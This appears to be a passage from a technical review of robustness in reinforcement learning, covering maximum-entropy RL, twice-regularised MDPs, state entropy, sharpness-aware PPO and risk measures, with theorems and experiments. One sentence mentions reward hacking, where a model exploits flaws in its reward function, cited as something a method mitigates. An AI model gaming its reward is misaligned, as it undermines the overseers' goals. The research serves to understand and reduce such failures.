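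Whether the policy samples its actions could change the results. Suppose a policy goes left or right around a table with equal probability, and a new obstacle blocks the left side. If it samples, it reaches the goal half the time. If it always takes the same side, it reaches the goal every time or never. If it averages "left" and "right", it may drive straight into the table.

Eysenbach's blog post gives two intuitive reasons why MaxEnt RL should help, and only the first depends on sampling. First, a policy that knows many routes benefits from sampling when an obstacle blocks one of them. Second, a policy that has trained with its own random actions has practised recovering from disturbances, and it may keep that skill when it acts deterministically. This could explain why a deterministic policy gets good results after a push or a change of mass.

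Another experiment by Eysenbach and Levine shows that adding noise to a standard policy is not enough. In a two-dimensional maze, the MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically near penalised areas and more randomly in open space, and it often found a way around a new obstacle. A standard policy with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalised areas.

### Stated limits and an objection

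Eysenbach and Levine note that their uncertainty set differs from those commonly used in robust control, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust over those sets. The pessimistic reward is also hard to calculate when the noise varies between states, because this requires knowing or estimating the dynamics. They claim only that MaxEnt RL is a simple robust method, not that it is the best one. A user still has to choose the entropy weight.

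Derman and colleagues object that the link between entropy and uncertain dynamics is weak and applies only to specific uncertainty sets. By "weak" they mean that the link is a lower bound, not an equality. Maximising a lower bound finds the policy with the best guarantee, but another policy may have a better worst case. The bound can be far below the real return, as in the invented example, where the bound was 0.25 and the return was 10.

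Their second objection is that the analysis treats uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics separately, so it is unclear how a policy copes when both change. The later version of Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggests an answer. If the program receives its reward as part of the next observation, a change in reward becomes a change in dynamics, and the dynamics theorem covers both. This does not answer the objection about the lower bound.

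### A penalty that matches uncertain dynamics

Derman and colleagues looked for an exact equality. They write the changed transition probabilities out of a state s as P + D, where D is a table with one entry for each action and next state. The adversary may choose any D whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most α_P. The adversary may also change the rewards in that state by a vector of length at most α_r.

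The change D lowers the expected value of what comes next by

−γ ΣΣ π(a) D(s′|a) V(s′).

For a given length, the loss is greatest when each entry of D is proportional to −π(a) V(s′). It is then γ α_P times the length of the table with entries π(a) V(s′), and the length of a table of products is the product of the two lengths, ‖π‖ ‖V‖. With the loss from changed rewards, which is α_r ‖π‖ as before, the whole penalty is

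Ω = ‖π‖ (α_r + α_P γ ‖V‖).

Subtracting Ω from the ordinary equation for V in every state makes the solution exactly the policy's worst-case value. Derman and colleagues call the result a twice-regularised MDP, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The length ‖π‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so the penalty is still smaller for more random policies.

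The penalty has to include the value function V because new transition probabilities do harm only by leading to worse states. If all rewards in a task double, the same change of dynamics reduces return by twice as much, and the penalty doubles too because V doubles. An entropy bonus with a fixed weight stays the same, so it can't match the loss in both versions of the task.

The result is exact, but its uncertainty set is very conservative. The entries of D don't have to sum to zero, so the new "probabilities" may sum to less than 1. Take a grid of 25 squares where every step earns 0.1 and γ is 0.99. Every square is worth 10 under any valid transition probabilities. But with α_P = 0.002, the adversary can subtract 0.0004 from the probability of each next square. This has the same effect as ending the episode with probability 0.01 at every step, so the worst-case value falls to about 5.

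*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), which extends the 2021 paper, reports that Kumar and colleagues (2022) removed this problem by requiring true probabilities. The resulting policies are less cautious but take more computation.

### How large the changes may be

Derman and colleagues prove that if α_P satisfies two conditions, the new equation has a unique solution and repeated updates reach it. Both conditions severely restrict the guarantee.

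The first condition is that α_P is less than (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. Each update then reduces the remaining error. For a grid of 25 squares and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.002, which lets the adversary move about 0.14 per cent of an action's probability from one next square to another. On the same grid with γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.022. For a million states and γ = 0.99, it is 0.00001.

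The second condition ensures that a higher value in one state never lowers the calculated value of another. Derman and colleagues write it as a minimum over pairs of vectors and call its interpretation unclear. The minimum is the smallest transition probability out of the state, because the expression is lowest when the vectors single out one action and one next state. If any next state is impossible, α_P must be zero. The condition therefore allows no change in dynamics on a grid, where a single step cannot reach most squares.

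The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The algorithms converged in experiments that violate the second condition, although the convergence theorem does not cover those experiments.

### Planning and learning with the penalty

The penalty's practical advantage is speed. An ordinary robust method has to solve an optimisation problem for the adversary at every update, whereas the new method only calculates the length of V. Derman and colleagues compared computing times on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in one square and 10 in another.

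| Task | Ordinary method | Twice-regularised | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |

The twice-regularised and robust methods calculated the same values for the policy, as the theorem predicts. The experiment did not test whether the resulting policies withstand changed dynamics.

These calculations require the nominal dynamics. The 2023 paper adds a version of Q-learning that learns from experience instead. Standard Q-learning adjusts the estimated value of each action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The new version subtracts α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖ from that target. The factor ‖π‖ is missing because the adversary now has a separate budget for each action, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Derman and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to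 the worst-case values if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Derman and colleagues tested twice-regularised Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. Shorter routes are riskier if the rover sometimes slips. Ordinary and twice-regularised Q-learning both reached the highest return within 4 seconds, while robust Q-learning took more than 2 minutes. They trained the policies without slips and then made slips more frequent. The twice-regularised policy lost less return than the ordinary one and did about as well as the robust one.

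A version with neural networks learned the control tasks cart-pole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and Mountaincar (driving an underpowered car up a hill). The program can't add up the squared values of infinitely many states, so it estimates ‖V‖ from a batch of stored states. The estimate grows with the batch size, so the method no longer corresponds to an exact uncertainty set. One learning step on the cart-pole took 0.83 milliseconds, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary method and 7.7 for the robust one.

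Derman and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and then changed physical properties such as mass and gravity, either from the start of an episode or suddenly after 20 steps. The twice-regularised policies were generally about as robust as those trained with the robust method, and more robust than the ordinary policies. When only the mass of the pole changed, all three did about equally well. On Mountaincar, the twice-regularised method performed much better when gravity changed, but its reward had also been higher in the training environment.

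The penalty probably did not make these policies more robust in the way the theory describes. Derman and colleagues used the same α_r and α_P for every state and action, so at any moment the penalty was the same everywhere and lowered the reward for each step by a fixed amount. On the cart-pole, a small deduction slightly reduces the reward for each balanced step, and the best policy is still to balance for as long as possible. In the other two tasks, every step already has a reward of −1, and the best policy is still to reach the goal as fast as possible. On the rover's grid, a deduction per step favours short routes, which are riskier. The best policy is therefore no safer than before, and the measured gains must come from the course of training or from chance. To change the best policy in a useful way, the penalty would have to be larger for actions whose effects are more uncertain, or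 include ‖π‖.

### Comparison with PPO, TRPO and MPO

| Regulariser | Depends on the value function | Still acts at convergence | Changes of dynamics it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's KL limit, PPO's clipping | No | No | None proved |
| MPO's KL limits | Only through the temperature | No | None proved |
| PPO's entropy bonus | No | Yes | None proved |
| Entropy term of MaxEnt RL | No | Yes | Lower bound over a set that depends on the policy |
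| Twice-regularised penalty | Yes | Yes | All changes up to length α_P, exactly |

Derman and colleagues list the uncertainty sets that match the usual regularisers. For entropy and for a KL penalty towards a fixed policy, the rewards vary but the dynamics stay fixed at the nominal ones. This is consistent with the theorem about MaxEnt RL, because Derman and colleagues ask which changes a regulariser matches exactly for the training reward, while Eysenbach and Levine give a lower bound for a different reward.

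Derman and colleagues cite TRPO as the source of the KL penalty, but their calculation uses a fixed reference policy, whereas TRPO's reference policy changes with each update.

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem does not apply to MPO, whose action values contain no entropy term, although they count MPO among the MaxEnt methods. MPO's temperature η rises with the scale of the rewards, as the twice-regularised penalty does, but it limits only the next update and does not lower the value of a policy that depends on fragile dynamics. To lower that value, Mankowitz and colleagues had to change how MPO calculates its action values.

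The theorem does not cover PPO's entropy bonus either, because the bonus leaves out entropy at future steps and PPO does not train on the pessimistic reward.

Adding the twice-regularised penalty to PPO or TRPO is not straightforward. Both methods improve the policy by following a gradient, but the gradient of the penalty depends on how V changes with the policy, which in turn depends on the gradient of the penalty. Derman and colleagues derived a usable gradient for uncertain rewards, where V does not appear in the penalty, but left uncertain dynamics to future work.

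## What an entropy term can and cannot protect against: results from 2025

The 2021 theorems established a lower bound for MaxEnt RL under changed dynamics, but an exact worst case only for a penalty that includes the value function. They left open whether a better proof could turn the lower bound for entropy into an equality. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that no proof can do so.

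### The impossibility theorem

Let Ω(π, P) be a regulariser that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, and let U be a set of dynamics that depends on nothing else either. Suppose that for every reward function

min over P̃ in U of R(π; P̃) = R(π; P) + Ω(π, P).

The theorem is that Ω must then be zero for every policy. The proof uses a reward function that gives the same reward c for every action in every state. Changing the dynamics may change which states the agent visits, but not the rewards it collects, so its worst-case return equals its nominal return and Ω(π, P) = 0. Since Ω does not depend on the rewards, it is zero for all other reward functions too.

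In the simplest case, c = 0, every reward is zero. No change of dynamics can then reduce the return, yet an entropy bonus still adds to the objective. This case also covers uncertainty sets like the one Derman and colleagues used, in which probabilities may sum to less than 1. Their penalty for uncertain dynamics is zero here, as it should be, because it is proportional to the norm of V, and V is zero when all rewards are.

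The theorem does not rule out lower bounds or regularisers that depend on the rewards or the value function. It also concerns returns, so a regulariser could give the wrong worst-case return and still lead to the right policy. But an entropy bonus with a fixed weight can't lead to the right policy for every task, because it does not grow with the rewards. If the rewards are large enough, training produces a policy that is close to optimal in the nominal environment, even if that policy is fragile.

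### Policy entropy and state entropy

The entropy in earlier sections is policy entropy, the randomness of the action in each state. State entropy measures how evenly the program spreads its time over the states. If d(s) is the share of discounted time the program spends in state s, the state entropy is −Σ d(s) ln d(s). A robot that moves at random within one corridor has high policy entropy but low state entropy, while one that tours every room in a fixed order has high state entropy and no policy entropy.

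Ashlag and colleagues proved that a state entropy term, like a policy entropy term, protects exactly against a certain set of reward changes. Let Δ(s) be the average amount that the adversary takes off the policy's reward in state s. In the simplest version, the limit for a state entropy weight of α is

average over all states of e^(Δ(s)/α) ≤ 1.

For policy entropy, the limit is

average over visits of ln [ average over actions of e^(Δ(s,a)/α) ] ≤ 0.

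If a change lowers the reward of every action in a state by the same amount, Δ(s), the logarithm in the second limit equals Δ(s)/α. The limit therefore permits such changes only if they do not lower the policy's return at all. Policy entropy protects against local changes that make one action worse than another in the same state, but it guarantees nothing useful against changes that make a whole state worse.

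Suppose ten squares form two routes of five squares each, and α = 1. If a policy always uses the first route and spends equal time in each of its squares, the adversary can lower the reward in each of those squares by almost 0.69, provided it raises the rewards on the second route enough. If a policy spends equal time in all ten squares, no permitted change lowers its average reward. A state entropy term favours this second policy. A policy entropy term favours it only weakly, because choosing randomly between the routes adds at most 0.69 to the entropy once per trip, while small random movements along a single route add entropy at every step.

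The weight α also determines how much the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states and the adversary has an extra budget of 0.1. With a very small α, it can lower the average reward in each state by at most 0.1. With a very large α, the limit of 0.1 applies only to the mean cut over all states, so the adversary can lower the average reward in a single state by 10 if it leaves the others unchanged.

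For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues derived a lower bound similar to the one from 2021. Adding policy entropy with the same weight leaves the uncertainty set unchanged and lowers the bound, although they do not claim either bound is tight. Two limitations of the bound matter for blocked routes. It excludes any change that makes a previously visited state unreachable, as a new wall does. It also depends on the average logarithm of the reward, so it drops to zero if the policy visits any state without a reward.

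### Blocked routes and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues compared policies trained with no regulariser, with policy entropy and with state entropy. They used A2C on an eight-by-eight grid with a reward only at the goal, and PPO on a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They gave each regulariser the largest weight that reduced the return in the training environment by less than 5 per cent. They then trained 25 policies of each kind and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

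When a wall six squares long blocked part of the grid, the policies with state entropy reached the goal far more often than the others. When seven single blocks appeared at random, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. When the goal moved, policy entropy helped somewhat and state entropy helped more, especially if the new goal was far from the old one. In the puck task, three blocks obstructed the direct path, and the policies with state entropy again succeeded substantially more often. These results match the distinction between local and global changes, even though the lower bound does not cover the walls.

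The policies trained with state entropy also used some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both and continued training it for two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it performed about as well with the obstacle as before. This is good evidence that its robustness to the obstacle came from state entropy.

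The designers helped the method by calculating state entropy only over the quantities that matter most for getting around an obstacle: the position of the puck, or the position and direction of the agent in the grid. They did not test changes in mass or friction.

In the similar puck test from 2021, policy entropy alone was often enough for the agent to get around the blocks. That test used soft actor-critic, whose entropy term also counts entropy at later steps, unlike PPO's bonus. This may explain why the results differ, though the two studies also used different settings.

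### The cost of measuring state entropy

A program can calculate policy entropy in a state from the action probabilities. To estimate state entropy, it has to sample many rollouts (trajectories generated with the current policy) and measure how far apart the visited states are. According to Ashlag and colleagues, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of rollouts and D is the number of dimensions of the state. For the return or the policy entropy, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rollouts for the return, but 64 times as many for the entropy of a six-dimensional state. For the puck's two coordinates, D is 2, so the rates are equal.

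Estimating state entropy from too few rollouts can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the estimate uses one rollout at a time, the policy that scores best follows a single long route through as many states as possible. In a grid of two rows and six columns, that route zigzags through the squares on the way to the goal. This policy is deterministic, and one obstacle can block it.

In the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues split each batch of 32 rollouts into groups and estimated the entropy separately for each group. With groups of four, state entropy no longer clearly beat policy entropy when the obstacle was present. The return without the obstacle hardly changed, so tests in the training environment would not have revealed the problem.

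*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) presents a method that avoids this sampling and suggests that the method could also handle state entropy. The current version works only for deterministic dynamics and is meant for exploration, not robustness.

### PPO's entropy bonus under sensor noise

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether PPO's entropy bonus protects against noisy sensors. They used the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. Both systems are chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. For each system, they trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy levels, with accurate sensors. They then added random errors of three sizes to the observations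 and measured the percentage increase in cost compared with no noise.

On the Lorenz system, policies became more robust as the entropy level rose, up to the highest level tested. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, robustness improved up to an intermediate level and then got worse, particularly at the highest level. The best amount of entropy therefore depends on the task.

In these experiments, the weight of the entropy bonus fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, and after that all the policies were trained on the same objective. The bonus therefore did not change which policy was best in the end, so the theorems about entropy do not explain the result. The bonus must have made the policies more robust by changing the course of training, which is how a drift regulariser would have to work too, and the experiments suggest that such effects can last.

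The robustness measure divides the rise in cost by the original cost, so a policy can look more robust only because its original cost was higher. If noise raises one policy's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 25, the second looks twice as robust, although both costs rose by 5 and the first policy performs better with and without noise.

### Smooth policies and Fisher information

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suspected that early randomness leads training to a flatter optimum, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the return. Researchers in supervised learning have linked flat optima to good performance on new data.

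They measured the flatness of the return indirectly. One measure is the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. This product limits how fast the policy's average action can change when the observation changes, which matters if the sensors are noisy. Another is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Fisher information matrix, which the natural gradient also uses.

For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution of fixed width, the trace is the squared sensitivity of the average action to the weights, divided by the variance. Doubling the standard deviation therefore cuts the trace to a quarter, even if the average action stays the same in every state. So a low trace can mean that the policy is smooth or merely that it is random.

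Both measures roughly correlated with robustness. On the Lorenz system, the product of the matrix sizes fell as the entropy level rose, and the most robust group had lower Fisher values. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the product fell and then rose at the highest entropy level. Fisher values were tightly grouped at intermediate levels, but some were extremely large at zero entropy and at the highest level.

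This is moderate evidence for the proposed mechanism. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compared plots of the groups and gave no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear whether either measure predicts which of two policies trained at the same entropy level is more robust. The entropy level might also affect smoothness and robustness separately.

They also recorded the KL divergence between successive policies. It was largest at the two lowest entropy levels on the Lorenz system, and at the zero and highest levels on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system. Policies that changed more during training therefore tended to be less robust. This hints at a benefit from small updates, but the experiment varied only the entropy bonus. Testing this would require varying the clip range or a KL limit.

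### Training for flat optima

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) trained PPO to seek flat optima directly, using a technique from supervised learning called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM estimates which small change to the weights would do the most harm, calculates the gradient at those altered weights and applies it to the original ones. This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one.

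The theorem links flatness to errors in the actions. It assumes a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve of fixed width. A small weight change e shifts the average action by about Je, where J is the matrix of the average action's derivatives with respect to the weights. If the return stays the same for every weight change up to size E, it must also stay the same for the action shifts those changes produce, whose size is at most about ‖J‖E.

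The proof establishes less than the theorem claims. It shows that the shifts produced by the weight changes are no larger than ‖J‖E, but a guarantee would have to cover every shift up to some size. The weights also affect many states at once. If every small weight change moves the actions in two states in the same direction, we can't infer from flatness how the policy handles an error that pushes them in opposite directions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with the extra assumption that J has full row rank, which means that any small shift of the action in a given state can be produced by some weight change. It applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward function.

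Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument about changed dynamics and rewards, so their case depends on their experiments. They trained PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots, with five seeds each, and averaged 100 test runs per policy. The table shows returns before and after each change.

| Change | Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the actions | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
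| | PPO with SAM | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

PPO with and without SAM used the same clip range, so clipping can't explain the difference. Better training can't explain all of it either, because the two versions earned similar returns on the walker with the normal torso. With the heavier torso, PPO with SAM kept its return, but ordinary PPO lost 84 per cent of its return and so was again fragile despite its clipping.

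Lee and Yoon also report results for TRPO, but those under changed mass and friction match PPO's to the last digit on all three robots. Two different algorithms would not produce identical returns, so this is probably a copying error. Only the test with noisy actions provides separate evidence about TRPO. In that test, SAM raised the half-cheetah's return from 1,502 to 3,975.

SAM's gains also do not closely follow the measured flatness. Lee and Yoon report the largest curvature at the optimum, which is lower when the optimum is flatter. SAM reduced it from 15,193 to 276 on the half-cheetah but only from 131 to 81 on the hopper. Yet the heavier torso halved the hopper's return without SAM and did not reduce it with SAM. Flatness may partly explain the gains, but SAM could also have improved the policies in other ways.

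Another test added random noise to the rewards during training and then measured returns in the normal environment. Policies trained with SAM lost less return. The noise averaged zero, so it did not change the task. The result is therefore evidence about training stability, not about robustness to a changed reward function.

### Entropy near a cliff

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied entropy in tasks where some states count as failures, such as falling off a cliff. They examined whether a policy still avoids failure when random errors disturb its actions.

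In a grid with four possible moves, the policy entropy in an open square can reach ln 4, or 1.39. If a fence rules out the move over the cliff, the entropy in a square at the edge is at most ln 3, or 1.10. A policy trained with MaxEnt RL therefore tends to keep away from the edge, and a larger entropy weight moves its most likely route further away. This leaves more room to recover if an error pushes the agent towards the cliff.

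Most tasks have no hard constraint that prevents failure, so a penalty for failure has to replace it. Massiani and colleagues proved that, for any entropy weight, a large enough penalty produces a policy as close as desired to the constrained one. However, the penalty has to grow with the entropy weight. Suppose an unsafe action carries a penalty of 10 and is otherwise as good as a safe one. The policy takes the unsafe action 0.00005 times as often as the safe one with an entropy weight of 1, and 0.37 times as often with a weight of 10.

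They then trained soft actor-critic without noise and tested it with random errors in its actions for 100 episodes at each entropy weight. In one task, the reward increased as a pendulum got closer to a lean of 40 degrees, but the motor was too weak to hold it there, and the policy failed if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. With larger entropy weights, the policy held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. On the hopper, larger weights also gave more protection, but the robot hopped more slowly, and some policies stood still.

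In these tests, the policy always took its most probable action, so the protection did not come from random actions at test time. The guarantees for changed rewards do rely on such randomness. For tasks with a fence, Massiani and colleagues also proved that a larger entropy weight never lowers the policy's expected future entropy, which they use to measure how many safe actions stay open to it. They showed only by experiment that this protects the policy from errors in its actions. They advise against reducing the entropy weight during training if robustness matters. The PPO policies on the Lorenz system benefited from entropy even though its weight fell to zero, but that test concerned noisy sensors, and no one has compared keeping the weight with reducing it on the same task.

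### Rare disasters

People who want a robust policy often care most about its worst episodes. A common measure is the conditional value at risk, for instance the average return in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. It captures bad outcomes that arise by chance in an unchanged environment. Ashlag and colleagues proved that for every entropy weight, there are tasks in which the regularised policy does worse on this measure than the ordinary one by an arbitrarily large amount.

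The proof uses a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average. Suppose the safe action always gives 10, while the gamble gives −90 with probability 0.1 and 21 otherwise, which averages 9.9. Without an entropy term, the best policy always takes the safe action. With an entropy weight of 1, the best policy gambles 47.5 per cent of the time, because the averages differ by only 0.1. Its average return is still 9.95, but the average over its worst 5 per cent of episodes is −85 instead of 10.

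The entropy term ignores how risky each action is, so it can also prevent disasters by accident. If the gamble had the slightly higher average, the ordinary policy would always take it, and entropy would cut the number of disasters by almost half. The theorem therefore shows that entropy provides no general protection against rare disasters, but it doesn't show that entropy usually makes them more likely.

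### Tasks that need precision

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, showed that entropy can also prevent a program from learning the task at all. In their example, actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

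The best policy goes to the good state and then acts precisely. But for continuous actions, entropy depends on the width of the range that the policy uses. With an entropy weight of 1, acting at random over the whole range in the bad state gives a reward of −1 plus an entropy of ln 2, or −0.31 in total. Acting at random within the narrow range in the good state gives 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. The bad state therefore scores higher under the MaxEnt objective, and the best policy for that objective goes there 57 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic did even worse, because it draws its actions from a single bell curve, which it centred on the positive actions. PPO without an entropy bonus learned the right policy.

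Zhang and colleagues also proved that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. Adding suitable intermediate states can make the MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the true best policy keeps its return. The construction is artificial, so we can't infer from the theorem how common the problem is.

Their experiments suggest that it arises in realistic tasks. They compared soft actor-critic with PPO, whose entropy bonus they set to zero, using five seeds per task. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor but failed when it had to control all four rotors separately. It did better than PPO on the hopper, on a two-part arm and on a task with a wall in front of the goal, where PPO got stuck because it stopped exploring too early.

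PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a modified soft actor-critic. It learns action values with and without entropy, and uses the values without entropy wherever the two differ greatly. It did better than the original on the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence that the entropy term caused much of the original's poor performance. Adjusting a single entropy weight automatically during training helped on some of the difficult tasks, but soft actor-critic still did not match PPO. All these comparisons were made in the training environment, so they measure how well each algorithm learned the task, not how robust PPO's more precise policies are.
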